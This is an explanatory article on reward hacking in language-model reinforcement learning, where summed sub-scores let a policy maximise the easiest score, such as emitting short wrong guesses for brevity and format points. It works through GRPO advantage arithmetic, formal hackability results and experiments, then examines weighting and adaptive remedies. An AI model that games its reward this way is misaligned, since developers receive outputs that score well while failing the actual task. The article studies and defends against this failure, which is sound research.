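# Reward hacking by maximising the easiest sub-score, and multiplicative gates as a defence

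## Rewards made of several scores, and the learned critics that give them

Reward hacking is a failure of reinforcement learning in which training raises the score that developers measure while the quality they wanted stalls or falls. Language models are prone to one form of it because their developers usually train them on a sum of several scores, such as correctness, formatting and brevity, and the total can rise through whichever score is easiest to increase. One defence is to multiply the scores instead of adding them, or to count the secondary scores only when the response meets the main criterion. Such a factor or condition is called a *gate*.

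### Training on a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy*. It assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. At each training step, the policy produces a few responses to a prompt, and a program or another model gives each one a numerical score, the *reward*, which is the only way the developers' intentions affect training. An update to the policy's parameters then makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

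One score rarely covers everything a reward's designers intend. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a technical answer, which has to reach the right conclusion, use precise terms, respect the caveats of the method and connect the evidence. A pass-or-fail mark does not distinguish an answer that meets most of these requirements from one that meets none.

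A reward can gain scores as developers try to fix problems in a model's output. DeepSeek-AI trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero on two rule-based scores, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning between designated tags. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a score for the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. This slightly reduced performance, which the company accepted for the sake of readability.

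Some scores are added only to limit the side effects of another score. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) notes that checklist rewards favour longer answers, so its training setup subtracts a full point when a solution exceeds 750 words or lacks the required tags.

Each component of such a reward is a *sub-score*, and the *composite reward* is the single number computed from them. The *primary* score represents performance on the task itself, and *auxiliary* scores represent desirable extras.

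### Programs, reward models and judges

Programs supply the most dependable sub-scores. An answer checker extracts the final answer to a mathematics problem and compares it with a reference, while unit tests run code and check whether it behaves as required. Both make mistakes, though in opposite directions. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular answer checkers and found precision above 99%, so an accepted answer was almost certainly right. Average recall was only 86%, so the checkers rejected about one correct answer in seven, typically because it was written in an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours". Recall was lower still for stronger models and harder problems.

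Unit tests more often let wrong work through. In *SWE-bench Verified*, a benchmark of repairs to real software, an attack allowed repeated attempts found a patch known to be wrong that passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. The figure comes from *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors.

When no program can judge a response, developers use a *reward model*. People compare pairs of responses, and the model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that response A beats response B is a logistic function of A's score minus B's. Only the difference between scores matters in that formula, so the score has no natural zero, which makes it awkward to add to another score or multiply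 by.

A reward model also learns to reward features that tended to accompany human approval. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that longer responses are over-represented among the preferred ones in the training data, and that annotators systematically reward sycophancy, meaning agreement with or deference to the user. It also lists overconfidence and the position of the answer among the known biases. *One Bias After Another* (2026) adds sensitivity to the writing style of particular model families, and finds biases even in state-of-the-art reward models. To guard against such biases in its own reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek-AI used another language model to compare the responses, queried it four times per pair with the order shuffled, kept only pairs with a clear difference, and matched the lengths of chosen and rejected responses across the dataset.

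The third source is a *language-model judge*, a general model instructed to grade. It often works from a *rubric*, a checklist of criteria that are usually weighted. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models use reference answers to write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 items for each of roughly 40,000 medical and scientific prompts. A judge then marked each criterion as met or unmet.

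The reliability of such verdicts depends heavily on the judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared several judges' verdicts on each criterion with the majority vote of a panel of three frontier models. On science prompts, 19.8% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts credited a criterion that the panel rejected, and 4.4% rejected one that the panel credited. For the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 5.5% and 2.4%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a weaker judge, they were 37.1% and 1.0% on medical prompts. The panel also consists of models, so these figures measure agreement with better judges rather than accuracy, but the judges clearly lean towards generosity. Gupta and Joshi, however, cite a mathematics reward model that leaned the other way, passing only 2.0% of wrong responses and rejecting 39.2% of correct ones.

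Whether a judge's errors are shared across criteria matters more than how often they occur. Bhattarai and colleagues analyse the favourable case, in which a rubric has M equally weighted criteria and the judge's errors on them are independent, with mean zero and variance τ². The variance of the total error is then τ²/M, so ten criteria reduce it to a tenth of the variance for one. An error that the criteria share, such as a bias towards confident prose, does not shrink as criteria are added, and it is also the kind that a policy can learn to trigger.

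Reward models and judges are both *learned critics*, meaning trained models that score responses. Textbooks use "critic" for the value function in actor-critic algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO). This is a network that predicts how much reward a partly written response will go on to receive. Its predictions provide a baseline for comparison but do not determine what counts as a good response. A training run without a value function can still contain several learned critics.

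### From several scores to one number

The standard way to combine sub-scores is a weighted sum, or *additive reward*. For a prompt x and a response y,

R(x, y) = w₁s₁(x, y) + w₂s₂(x, y) + … + w_K s_K(x, y),

where s₁ to s_K are the sub-scores and w₁ to w_K their weights. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives this as the general form of a rubric reward. Gunjal and colleagues also divide by the sum of the weights, so that a prompt with twenty criteria and a prompt with seven yield rewards on the same scale. They set the weights by category: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Take a rubric with one criterion of each kind. The weights add up to 2.9, and a response that meets the essential and the optional criterion alone earns 1.3/2.9, or about 0.45. A plain correctness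 check is the special case with a single criterion.

DeepSeek-R1 summed its reward scores throughout. In the last stage of training, the reward was the sum of a reasoning term, a general term and the language score, and the general term was a reward model's output plus a format score. The total therefore combined scores computed by a program with scores from a learned critic.

That total still has to become a change in the policy. Most of the experiments on composite rewards use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to save the memory and computation that PPO spends on its value function. GRPO takes its baseline from a group of responses to the same prompt instead. If the group's rewards are r₁ to r_n, the *advantage* of response i is

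Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

A positive advantage raises the response's probability, a negative one lowers it, and the size governs how strongly.

Suppose a problem yields four responses, and the reward is one point for a correct answer plus one point for a short one. The mean reward is 1 and the deviations from it are 1, 0, 0 and −1, so the standard deviation is √(2/4), about 0.71.

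| Response | Correct | Short | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

Training makes A more likely and D less likely. B and C come out level, though only B solves the problem.

A response's advantage depends on the other responses in its group. If the other three had all earned nothing, B's single point would have been compared with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, for an advantage of +1.73. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Doubling the whole reward leaves the advantages unchanged, because the mean and the standard deviation double with it, so only the relative weights of the scores matter. Variants of the algorithm treat the standard deviation differently. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on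 One Number* (2026) explains that one of them, Dr. GRPO, does not divide by it. The four advantages in the table would then be 1, 0, 0 and −1.

### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the term its first formal definition. Let J(π) stand for the average reward that a policy π earns. The true reward measures what the developers want, and the proxy is the reward they actually train on. The two are *hackable* if there exist policies π and π′ such that

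J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

The step from π to π′ looks like progress and is a loss. If no such two policies exist, the rewards are *unhackable*.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, for an owner who values each clean room equally. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores one point and cleaning the other two rooms scores none, although the owner would prefer to have those two rooms clean. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot's plan is a fixed list of rooms.

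That safety disappears if the robot can randomise. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 by the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, but always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 by the proxy and is worth 1.5 to the owner.

The paper's main theorem is relevant to language models because they randomise. According to the abstract, two reward functions can be unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies only if one of them is constant. The theorem also allows the case where both rewards rank all policies identically. For a single prompt, a policy's average reward is linear in its probabilities, because it is the sum of each response's reward times its probability. Each non-constant reward function therefore has one direction of steepest increase, which is the same everywhere in the space of policies. Unless the two directions coincide, some small shift of probability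 raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The theorem still holds if we consider only policies that already score close to the best on the proxy.

The theorem implies that no sum, product or gate will yield a composite reward that is safe against every possible shift of probability, unless it already ranks policies as the true reward does. But it is a much weaker guide to what will happen in practice. Skalse and colleagues call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking". Training follows one path through the space of policies, and the theorem shows only that a harmful step exists somewhere in that space. The definition also counts a trivial reversal just as it counts a collapse. Skalse and colleagues also prove that, for any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, every reward has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. Since practically every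 composite reward is hackable under the general definition, the theorem can't be used to choose between two of them, and the choice has to rest on where training actually leads.

### A wrong score or a misleading combination

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) adapt the definition to account for this. They consider the policies that maximise the composite reward, since training pushes towards them. The composite exhibits *multi-reward hacking* if, for every such policy, some other policy does worse on the composite but better on the true reward. They stress that this is a property of the combination and not of any one sub-score.

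Two faults can produce it. A sub-score may itself be wrong, as when a judge credits a claim that the response never made. Or every sub-score may be accurate but their combination misleading. Li and colleagues illustrate the second fault with a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, which was asked for the remainder when 46 to the power 925 is divided by 21. After training on correctness alone, the model worked out the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). After training on correctness plus a point for staying under 200 tokens, it answered only "1", in 8 tokens. Both sub-scores were accurate, since the answer was wrong and the response was short.

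The checker had made no mistake there, so a better one would not have helped. Combining the scores differently would not have corrected the judge's error. With learned critics, a scoring error is hard to distinguish from a flaw in how the scores are combined, because either can raise the total. A mathematics checker with precision above 99% nearly rules out scoring errors, so tasks with such a checker are the best for studying flaws in the combination on their own.

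## How a policy comes to maximise the easiest score

### Every point counts the same

A weighted sum multiplies each sub-score by a fixed weight, however hard that score is to earn. Suppose an answer earns one point for being correct and one for being short. A policy then gains as much average reward from a ten-percentage-point rise in short answers as from the same rise in correct ones. Answering briefly takes a small change in behaviour, while solving more problems may take a lot of training, so the total rises fastest when the policy shortens its answers.

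The same trade is possible within a rubric. A response that misses a critical criterion can make up the lost reward by meeting easier ones, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls *compensation*. With the weights Gunjal and colleagues used, a medical answer that omits the essential diagnosis (1.0) but meets one important criterion (0.7) and one optional criterion (0.3) scores the same as an answer that gives the diagnosis but meets neither of the others.

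*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls the list of sub-scores that a response earns its *reward profile*, and calls it *profile aliasing* when different profiles have the same total. In the earlier example of four responses to one problem, the long, correct answer and the short, wrong one had the same total, so GRPO gave them the same advantage.

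Equal weights do not guarantee equal influence. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so a score can affect the advantages only if some responses earn it and others don't. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that the advantage correlates more strongly with the reward components that vary more. A pass-or-fail score that a response earns with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when half the responses pass. Suppose that brevity and correctness have equal weight, and that half of the responses to a hard problem are short and one in twenty is correct, independently of length. The variances are then 0.25 for brevity and 0.0475 for correctness, and the scores' correlations with the advantage are about 0.92 and 0.40, so brevity has more than twice the influence on the update.

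This imbalance could correct itself if the policy still produces enough correct answers after learning to be brief. Once nearly every response is short, brevity no longer varies and only correctness separates the responses, so the policy could then learn to be correct. But GRPO trains *on-policy*, meaning that the policy learns from responses it has just generated. If the responses became short by leaving out the working, the groups contain few correct answers for training to reinforce at that point.

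If every response in a group of eight is short and wrong, all eight rewards equal 1 and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. The same is true if one of the eight is instead long and correct, because it also earns one point. Only a response that is both short and correct would earn a higher reward. A policy that no longer works problems out will mostly produce such a response by guessing, and when it does, the update reinforces guessing. Yuan and colleagues call this *shortcut lock-in*.

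### A model with two ways to answer

Li and colleagues model the process simply enough to analyse it exactly. Their model has one prompt and two pass-or-fail scores, a primary and an auxiliary. The policy chooses among three actions. The *auxiliary action* always earns the auxiliary score, just as a bare guess always earns a point for brevity. The *primary action* is a proper attempt at the task, and the *null action* earns nothing.

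Two numbers describe the prompt. The *compatibility* η is the chance that a response earns both scores, and is the same for the auxiliary and primary actions. The *success rate* ρ is the chance that the primary action earns the primary score when it does not earn both. The possible outcomes are as follows.

| Outcome | Auxiliary action | Primary action |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores | η | η |
| Auxiliary score only | 1 − η | 0 |
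| Primary score only | 0 | (1 − η)ρ |
| Neither | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

Suppose the compatibility is 0.1 and the success rate is 0.9. The primary action then earns both scores 10% of the time, the primary score alone 81% of the time and nothing 9% of the time. It solves the task in 91% of cases, against 10% for the auxiliary action. If each score is worth one point, the auxiliary action averages 1 + 0.1 = 1.10 points and the primary action 0.91 + 0.10 = 1.01, so the sum favours the auxiliary action even though it usually fails the task.

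The difference of 0.09 comes entirely from the 9% of cases in which an honest attempt scores nothing. In general it equals (1 − η)(1 − ρ), which is positive whenever η and ρ are both below 1. The auxiliary action still scores higher on average however good the policy is at the task, as long as the action is more reliable than an honest attempt.

Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what the developers want. If their true reward gives correctness a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, the auxiliary action is worth 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19, and the primary action 0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.83. Training towards the auxiliary action then gives up most of the true reward. For true weights w_P and w_A, Li and colleagues show that maximising the sum hacks the true reward exactly when ρw_P is greater than w_A. If the developers valued the two scores equally, this would not be reward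 hacking, because the auxiliary action would be better by their own standard.

Their Theorem 1 applies not only to sums but to any *symmetric* reward, meaning one that treats the two scores alike, provided that one success earns more than none and two earn at least as much as one. If η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO's average update drives the probability of the auxiliary action to 1. This holds for every starting policy that gives all three actions a nonzero probability, for any group of two or more responses and for any learning rate.

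The proof couples the random outcomes of the auxiliary and primary actions so that, with probability η, both earn both scores and receive the same reward. Otherwise the auxiliary action always earns one score, while the primary action earns one with probability ρ and otherwise earns nothing. The primary action therefore never does better and sometimes does worse. If the other rewards in a group stay fixed, raising a response's reward never lowers its advantage, so the auxiliary action has the higher average advantage whatever the current policy. The rest of the proof shows that the null action dies out and that the auxiliary action then overtakes the primary one. The result also holds for Dr. GRPO, so dividing by the standard deviation is not the cause.

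A policy on this course can look healthy for a while. Li and colleagues start one with probabilities of 50% for the null action, 5% for the auxiliary action and 45% for the primary action. The early stages are easiest to follow under plain policy-gradient training, which changes each action's *logit*, the number that determines its probability. The change is proportional to the action's probability multiplied by its average reward minus the policy's average reward.

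The average at the start is about 0.51. The primary action is 0.50 above it and makes up 45% of the responses, for a product of 0.225. The auxiliary action is 0.59 above it but makes up only 5%, for a product of 0.030. The primary action's logit therefore rises much faster, and so does the true reward at first. As the null action disappears, the average climbs past 1.01. The primary action is then below average, so its logit falls, and the auxiliary action is the only one whose logit still rises. The true reward falls towards 0.19. Rising accuracy early in a run is therefore weak evidence that the reward is safe.

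The theorem describes the limit of training, which may take many updates to approach. From this starting point, with a learning rate of 0.1 and groups of eight, the auxiliary action takes 10,235 GRPO updates to reach a probability of 99%. If the compatibility is 0.2 instead of 0.1, it takes 16,543. With a compatibility of 0.8, a success rate of 0.5 and a starting probability of 1% for the auxiliary action, it takes about a million. These counts don't translate into training steps for a language model, but they show how slowly the auxiliary action can take over when responses often earn both scores.

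The result also changes if the primary action always succeeds. The auxiliary and primary actions then earn the same average reward, and training settles on whichever was more probable at the start. When the two started equally probable, simulated training with random groups ended on each action about half the time.

### Why a small weight may not help

One response is to give the auxiliary score a smaller weight. In the two-action model, the primary action has the higher average reward when the ratio of the auxiliary weight to the primary weight is below the success rate. The ratio therefore only has to be below 0.9 for a problem that the policy solves nine times in ten, but below 0.1 for one it solves one time in ten.

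Under GRPO even that may not be enough, because the advantage depends on the rewards' relative positions within the group and not on their size. Suppose none of eight responses solves the problem, one of them earns the auxiliary score, with weight w, and the other seven earn nothing. The mean reward is w/8. The successful response is 7w/8 above the mean, and the others are w/8 below it. The standard deviation is

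√{[(7w/8)² + 7(w/8)²] / 8} = √7 · w/8,

and the advantage of the response with the auxiliary score is

(7w/8) / (√7 · w/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65.

The weight cancels, so a lone short, wrong answer receives the same push whether brevity is worth a full point or a hundredth of a point. A lone correct answer would receive the same push in a group with no other reward. Some versions of GRPO, including the one Yuan and colleagues use, add a small constant to the standard deviation, which would weaken the push only when the weight is about as small as the constant. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so it gives the short, wrong answer an advantage of 7w/8, which is just under 0.09 for a weight of 0.1.

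A single correct answer in the group makes a large difference. If one response is correct and long (reward 1), another is wrong and short (0.1), and the other six earn nothing, the correct response has an advantage of +2.63 and the short, wrong one has −0.11. The small weight then works as intended. It therefore protects the policy on problems the policy can already solve sometimes, but not on those where the policy most needs to keep trying. If every response is a proper attempt, all eight fail 43% of the time when each has a 10% chance of success, and 0.4% of the time when each has a 50% chance.

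Li and colleagues computed the largest ratio of auxiliary to primary weight at which the primary action still wins in the two-action model, with groups of eight and a compatibility of zero. The table shows these ratios for two starting points. In the "strong start" column, the primary action begins with a probability of 85% and the auxiliary action with 5%. In the "weak start" column, they begin with 10% and 60%.

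| Success rate | Dr. GRPO | GRPO, strong start | GRPO, weak start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

A value of 1 means that any weight smaller than the primary one is safe, and 0 means that even a weight one-thousandth of the primary one is unsafe. At success rates of 0.2 and below, no ratio down to one-thousandth was safe, even from the strong start.

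GRPO tolerates a flawed reward better than Dr. GRPO does on easier problems and worse on hard ones, in both cases because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If seven responses are correct and earn a reward of 1, and an eighth earns only an auxiliary score worth 0.9, this division turns the small difference into an advantage of −2.65 for the eighth response.

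Since training sets mix easy and hard problems, Li and colleagues conclude that no single weight is safe for all of them. This conclusion is slightly stronger than their model supports, because the model treats each prompt separately. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so what it learns on one problem affects what it does on the next. Practice at working through easy problems might preserve the habit on hard ones, but guessing could spread in the same way. Only experiments can settle which effect is larger.

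### How a correct answer loses to a wrong one

Yuan and colleagues observed this failure in a mathematics training run with three equally weighted scores. The policy earned one point if its final answer matched the reference, and another if the whole response consisted of a reasoning block followed by an answer block. The length score was one point for responses of up to 2,800 tokens and fell steadily to zero at 3,000, where generation stopped.

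Between steps 35 and 40, the average total score rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The gain came from format and length, whose combined score (the total minus accuracy) rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of a possible 2. Responses became much shorter, and soon the most common kind was a wrong answer with full marks for format and length.

The length limit was generous enough that a solution of 2,500 tokens lost nothing. But a response that reached 3,000 tokens before finishing lost the length point and, because it never closed its answer block, the format point as well. Long reasoning on a difficult problem therefore risked losing two points for the chance of gaining one. A short guess secured both the length and format points, although the two scores were nominally separate.

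To see the effect on the advantages, suppose a group contains two wrong answers that are short and well formatted, one right answer that is badly formatted and close to 3,000 tokens long, and one response that fails on everything. The mean total score is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.83.

| Response | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, well formatted, short | 2 | +0.90 |
| Wrong, well formatted, short | 2 | +0.90 |
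| Right, badly formatted, long | 1 | −0.30 |
| Wrong, badly formatted, long | 0 | −1.51 |

The only correct response has a negative advantage, so the update makes it less likely, even though all three scores are accurate. If it had stayed under 2,800 tokens, it would have earned 2 points and only tied with the guesses.

Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GDEPO*, give a general condition for this. Let α be the weight of correctness, and let r̄₁ and r̄₀ be the average auxiliary reward of the correct and the incorrect responses in a group. Their inequality simplifies to

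α + r̄₁ < r̄₀.

When this condition holds, the correct responses trail the incorrect ones on the auxiliary scores by more, on average, than the reward for correctness, so at least one correct response must have a negative advantage. The condition holds in the table, where α is 1, r̄₁ is 0 and r̄₀ is 4/3.

Yan and colleagues also present the condition as necessary, but it isn't. Suppose two correct answers have totals of 3 and 1, and two wrong ones have totals of 2 and 1. The correct answers do better on average, but the one with a total of 1 is still below the group's mean of 1.75. A negative advantage for a correct answer is harmful when the answer scores below wrong ones, but it isn't always a fault. In a group where every answer is correct, the auxiliary scores can lower the probability of the worst-written ones, which is why developers add those scores.

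Their experiments use formal theorem proving, where a program called Lean checks every step of a proof. They trained an 8-billion-parameter prover, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, with a reward of +1 for a valid proof and −1 for an invalid one. Two other terms, each ranging from −1 to 1, penalised repetition and length, and all three terms had equal weights. A brief, invalid proof could therefore earn a total reward close to +1, while a long, repetitive but valid one could earn close to −1.

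With the extra terms, the prover solved an average of 83.2% of MiniF2F, a test set of school-olympiad problems, over ten runs, compared with 84.8% after training on validity alone and 84.6% with no further training. On PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, it solved 24, compared with 27 and 25 respectively. The extra terms did shorten its output, by nearly half on a third benchmark. Performance fell, as predicted, but it did not collapse and ended only slightly below its level before the further training.

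In a single run by Yuan and colleagues, equal-weight training lowered the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on three sets of competition problems from 55.9% to 37.5%, while its format score rose from 25.6% to 94.4%. On AIME, the hardest of the three, accuracy fell from 26.0% to 6.8%. But training with the same kind of reward on the same data nearly doubled the accuracy of DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, from 8.5% to 15.9%, while its format score rose from 19.9% to 97.8%.

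### When the easy score leaves the hard one alone

The improvement in DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base shows that an easy score does not always crowd out a hard one, even if the model starts with low accuracy. A small experiment on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, suggests the same, although the experimenter had expected the opposite. The policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, has half a billion parameters and trained on 100 problems in groups of eight. Separate runs rewarded format alone, accuracy alone, and a weighted sum of the two (0.7 accuracy, 0.3 format).

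| Reward | Format before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Accuracy only | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| Weighted sum | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

Format was the easier score, reaching 0.967 within 20 steps in the format-only run. In that run, the policy earned format points in a way that ruined its accuracy. When the reward was the sum of the two scores, however, both rose. Accuracy first dipped, to 0.223 after 20 steps, then recovered and ended about where it did in the accuracy-only run.

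This evidence is thin. There was one run of each kind, and each evaluation used 50 problems, so the rise in accuracy could be partly noise. The accuracy reward was also lax, since it accepted any response that contained the right number. The experiment does show that accuracy doesn't always collapse when one score is much easier than the other.

The most likely explanation is that putting an answer between tags doesn't make the problem harder to solve. In Li and colleagues' model, the primary action earns either both scores or neither. With a format score, a failed attempt can still earn the format point. Suppose that an attempt always earns the format point and is correct 30% of the time, while a well-formatted guess is correct 10% of the time. With equal weights, the attempt earns 1.30 on average and the guess 1.10, so the attempt scores higher. Theorem 1 doesn't apply here because it assumes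 that attempting the task puts the easy point at risk.

Length scores can compete with the task, since a model often needs many tokens to work out an answer. Most of the reported damage involves these scores. *GDPO* (2026) describes large drops in correctness as a model adapts to a length limit that is easier to satisfy than the task. Formatting can also compete with the task if a length cut-off stops the policy from closing its tags, as in Yuan and colleagues' mathematics run.

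Training a model to cite its sources can make its answers less correct. Yuan and colleagues trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages, with one score for correctness and another for whether the sources supported the response. The answer to one question, "Rob Davies", was in the passages. The response cited the right document and fluently described the Department of Trade and Industry, but never named him. On ELI5, a set of questions that call for long explanations, weighting the scores equally raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's citation score from 38.9 to 71.7 but lowered its correctness score from 21.7 to 14.8. On ASQA, where a program looks for specific short answers in the response, both scores rose, so the two evidently don't conflict on every kind of question.

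If the scores tend to rise and fall together, a policy has little opportunity to raise one at the expense of another. Yuan and colleagues also trained on helpfulness, correctness and coherence as scored by ArmoRM, a learned reward model, and found the three highly correlated. Training with equal weights improved all three. But because ArmoRM supplied both the rewards and the test scores, the test could not detect whether the policy had learned to exploit ArmoRM's errors.

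How often the policy already succeeds also matters. In the GSM8K experiment, about a quarter of the responses were correct at the start. If all the problems had been equally hard, roughly nine groups in ten would have contained at least one correct answer for the update to reinforce, and the weight of 0.7 would have scored that answer above responses that earned only the format reward. On problems that the policy almost never solves, most groups contain no correct answer, and the calculation with the advantage of 2.65 applies. However, low accuracy cannot be sufficient for a collapse, given what happened to DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base.

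The training algorithm may also matter. With the same three mathematics scores and equal weights, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average accuracy fell from 55.9% to 37.5% under GRPO, but only to 54.3% under PPO. PPO may be less prone to the problem because its baseline comes from a value function. But format compliance reached only 53.5% under PPO, so PPO may simply have moved the policy less far towards the easy scores.

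The failure seems to require, above all, that the easiest way to earn the auxiliary score makes success at the task less likely. The auxiliary score must also earn reward on its own and be more reliable than the primary one. The policy also has to sample the shortcut at least occasionally, since GRPO cannot reinforce a response that it never samples. Li and colleagues note that the shortcuts in their experiments had very low probability before training, so a developer who inspects a few hundred responses beforehand may see none of them.

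Even then, the collapse can take a long time to appear. Li and colleagues gave a 30-billion-parameter model one reward for correct answers and another for negative ones. Its accuracy matched a correctness-only run for most of training, then fell to 4.4%. The GSM8K policy had trained on only 100 problems when its run ended.

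## Remedies that keep the sum: weights, normalisation and constraints

When training improves an easy score at the expense of the task, a developer can keep the weighted sum but change the weights, rescale each score before adding it, or train for a set level of a score instead of the maximum. These methods differ mainly in how far a high score on one criterion can still make up for a low score on another.

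### Fixed weights

The most direct advice comes from a neighbouring field, evolutionary search. In Google's AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to a program, an evaluator scores each version, and the search builds on the best ones, but no policy is trained on the scores. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns users that if the objective is w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃, the search may find a way to raise S₂ regardless of the other two. It recommends simulating a few scoring outcomes first and lowering the weight of S₂, which may take two or three trial runs to calibrate. If solutions violate a constraint because the penalty is too small, it advises a much larger penalty. If that fails too, users should state in the problem description that such solutions are "invalid regardless of score". This last step doesn't rely on weights, but it changes only the instructions to the model.

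One set of weights that Yuan and colleagues tried in their mathematics experiment gave accuracy 1.5, and format and length 0.75 each. Simulating a few outcomes would have shown that a correct answer that fails on both format and length earns 1.5 points, the same as a wrong answer that satisfies both. These weights left the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct at 45.9%, avoiding less than half of the loss that equal weights had caused. A larger weight on accuracy would break the tie, but GRPO's standardisation can still cancel the weights on problems where no response in the group is correct.

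In practice, lowering a weight can have little effect until it falls below some threshold. *GDPO* describes runs on DeepSeek-R1-7B with a correctness weight of 1 and progressively smaller weights for staying under 4,000 tokens. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong responses on AIME by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. Li and colleagues likewise found that a smaller weight often only postponed the collapse.

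Weights can also reflect how far a developer trusts each score. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate about 70,000 pairs of responses against ten safety rules. The more evenly a rule's ratings were spread over the scale, the less often they favoured the response that people preferred, with a correlation of −0.93 between the entropy of the ratings and their accuracy. *ENCORE* therefore weights rule k in proportion to e^(−H_k/2), where H_k is the entropy of its ratings. With two rules whose entropies are 0.5 and 1.5, the weights are 0.62 and 0.38.

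Giving low-entropy rules more weight reduces the influence of a noisy judge, but it doesn't address easy scores. A rule that almost every response satisfies also has low entropy, so it receives a large weight. *ENCORE* measured how well the combined score predicts human preferences, which doesn't show how a policy would behave when trained on that score.

### Weights that change during training

An easy score needs little encouragement once the policy has learned to earn it. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose *adaptive multi-reward projection* (AMRP), which recalculates the weights at each training step from running statistics for each score. These are its average μ, its standard deviation σ and the latest change in its average, Δ. With the default settings, and leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the three signals for score i are

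- shortfall: Sᵢ = softplus(5(μ̄ − μᵢ)),
- volatility: Vᵢ = 1 + σᵢ/μᵢ,
- progress: Pᵢ = softplus(−5Δᵢ).

Here μ̄ is the mean of all the scores' averages, and softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ) is smooth, always positive and increases with z. The shortfall signal is large when a score lags behind the others, the volatility signal when it varies a lot relative to its average, and the progress signal when it has stalled or fallen. Each weight is proportional to the product SᵢVᵢPᵢ, rescaled so that the weights average 1. The multiplication affects only the weights, so the reward remains a sum.

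Suppose 25% of responses are correct, 60% earn the format point, 60% earn the length point, and none of these averages is changing. Accuracy then has a shortfall signal of 1.44 and a volatility signal of 2.73, while format and length each have 0.44 and 1.82. The resulting weights are 2.13 for accuracy and 0.44 for each of the others, so a correct answer that misses the format and length points earns 2.13, and a wrong answer that gets both earns 0.87. Under equal weights, the correct answer would have earned 1 point and the wrong answer 2.

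The table shows the effect on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, averaged over the same three sets of competition problems as before.

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy on AIME | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 26.0 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal weights | 37.5 | 6.8 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Fixed weights, 1.5 : 0.75 : 0.75 | 45.9 | 12.2 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 32.0 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

AMRP turned a large loss of accuracy into a gain of about five points over the untrained model. Its format and length scores were each roughly 25 points lower than with equal weights, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to long solutions that run into the token limit. A developer who valued the three scores equally would prefer the equal-weight policy, which averages 75.4 across them, compared with 66.8 for AMRP. No run was trained on accuracy alone, so the comparison does not show whether the auxiliary scores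 contributed to the gain in accuracy.

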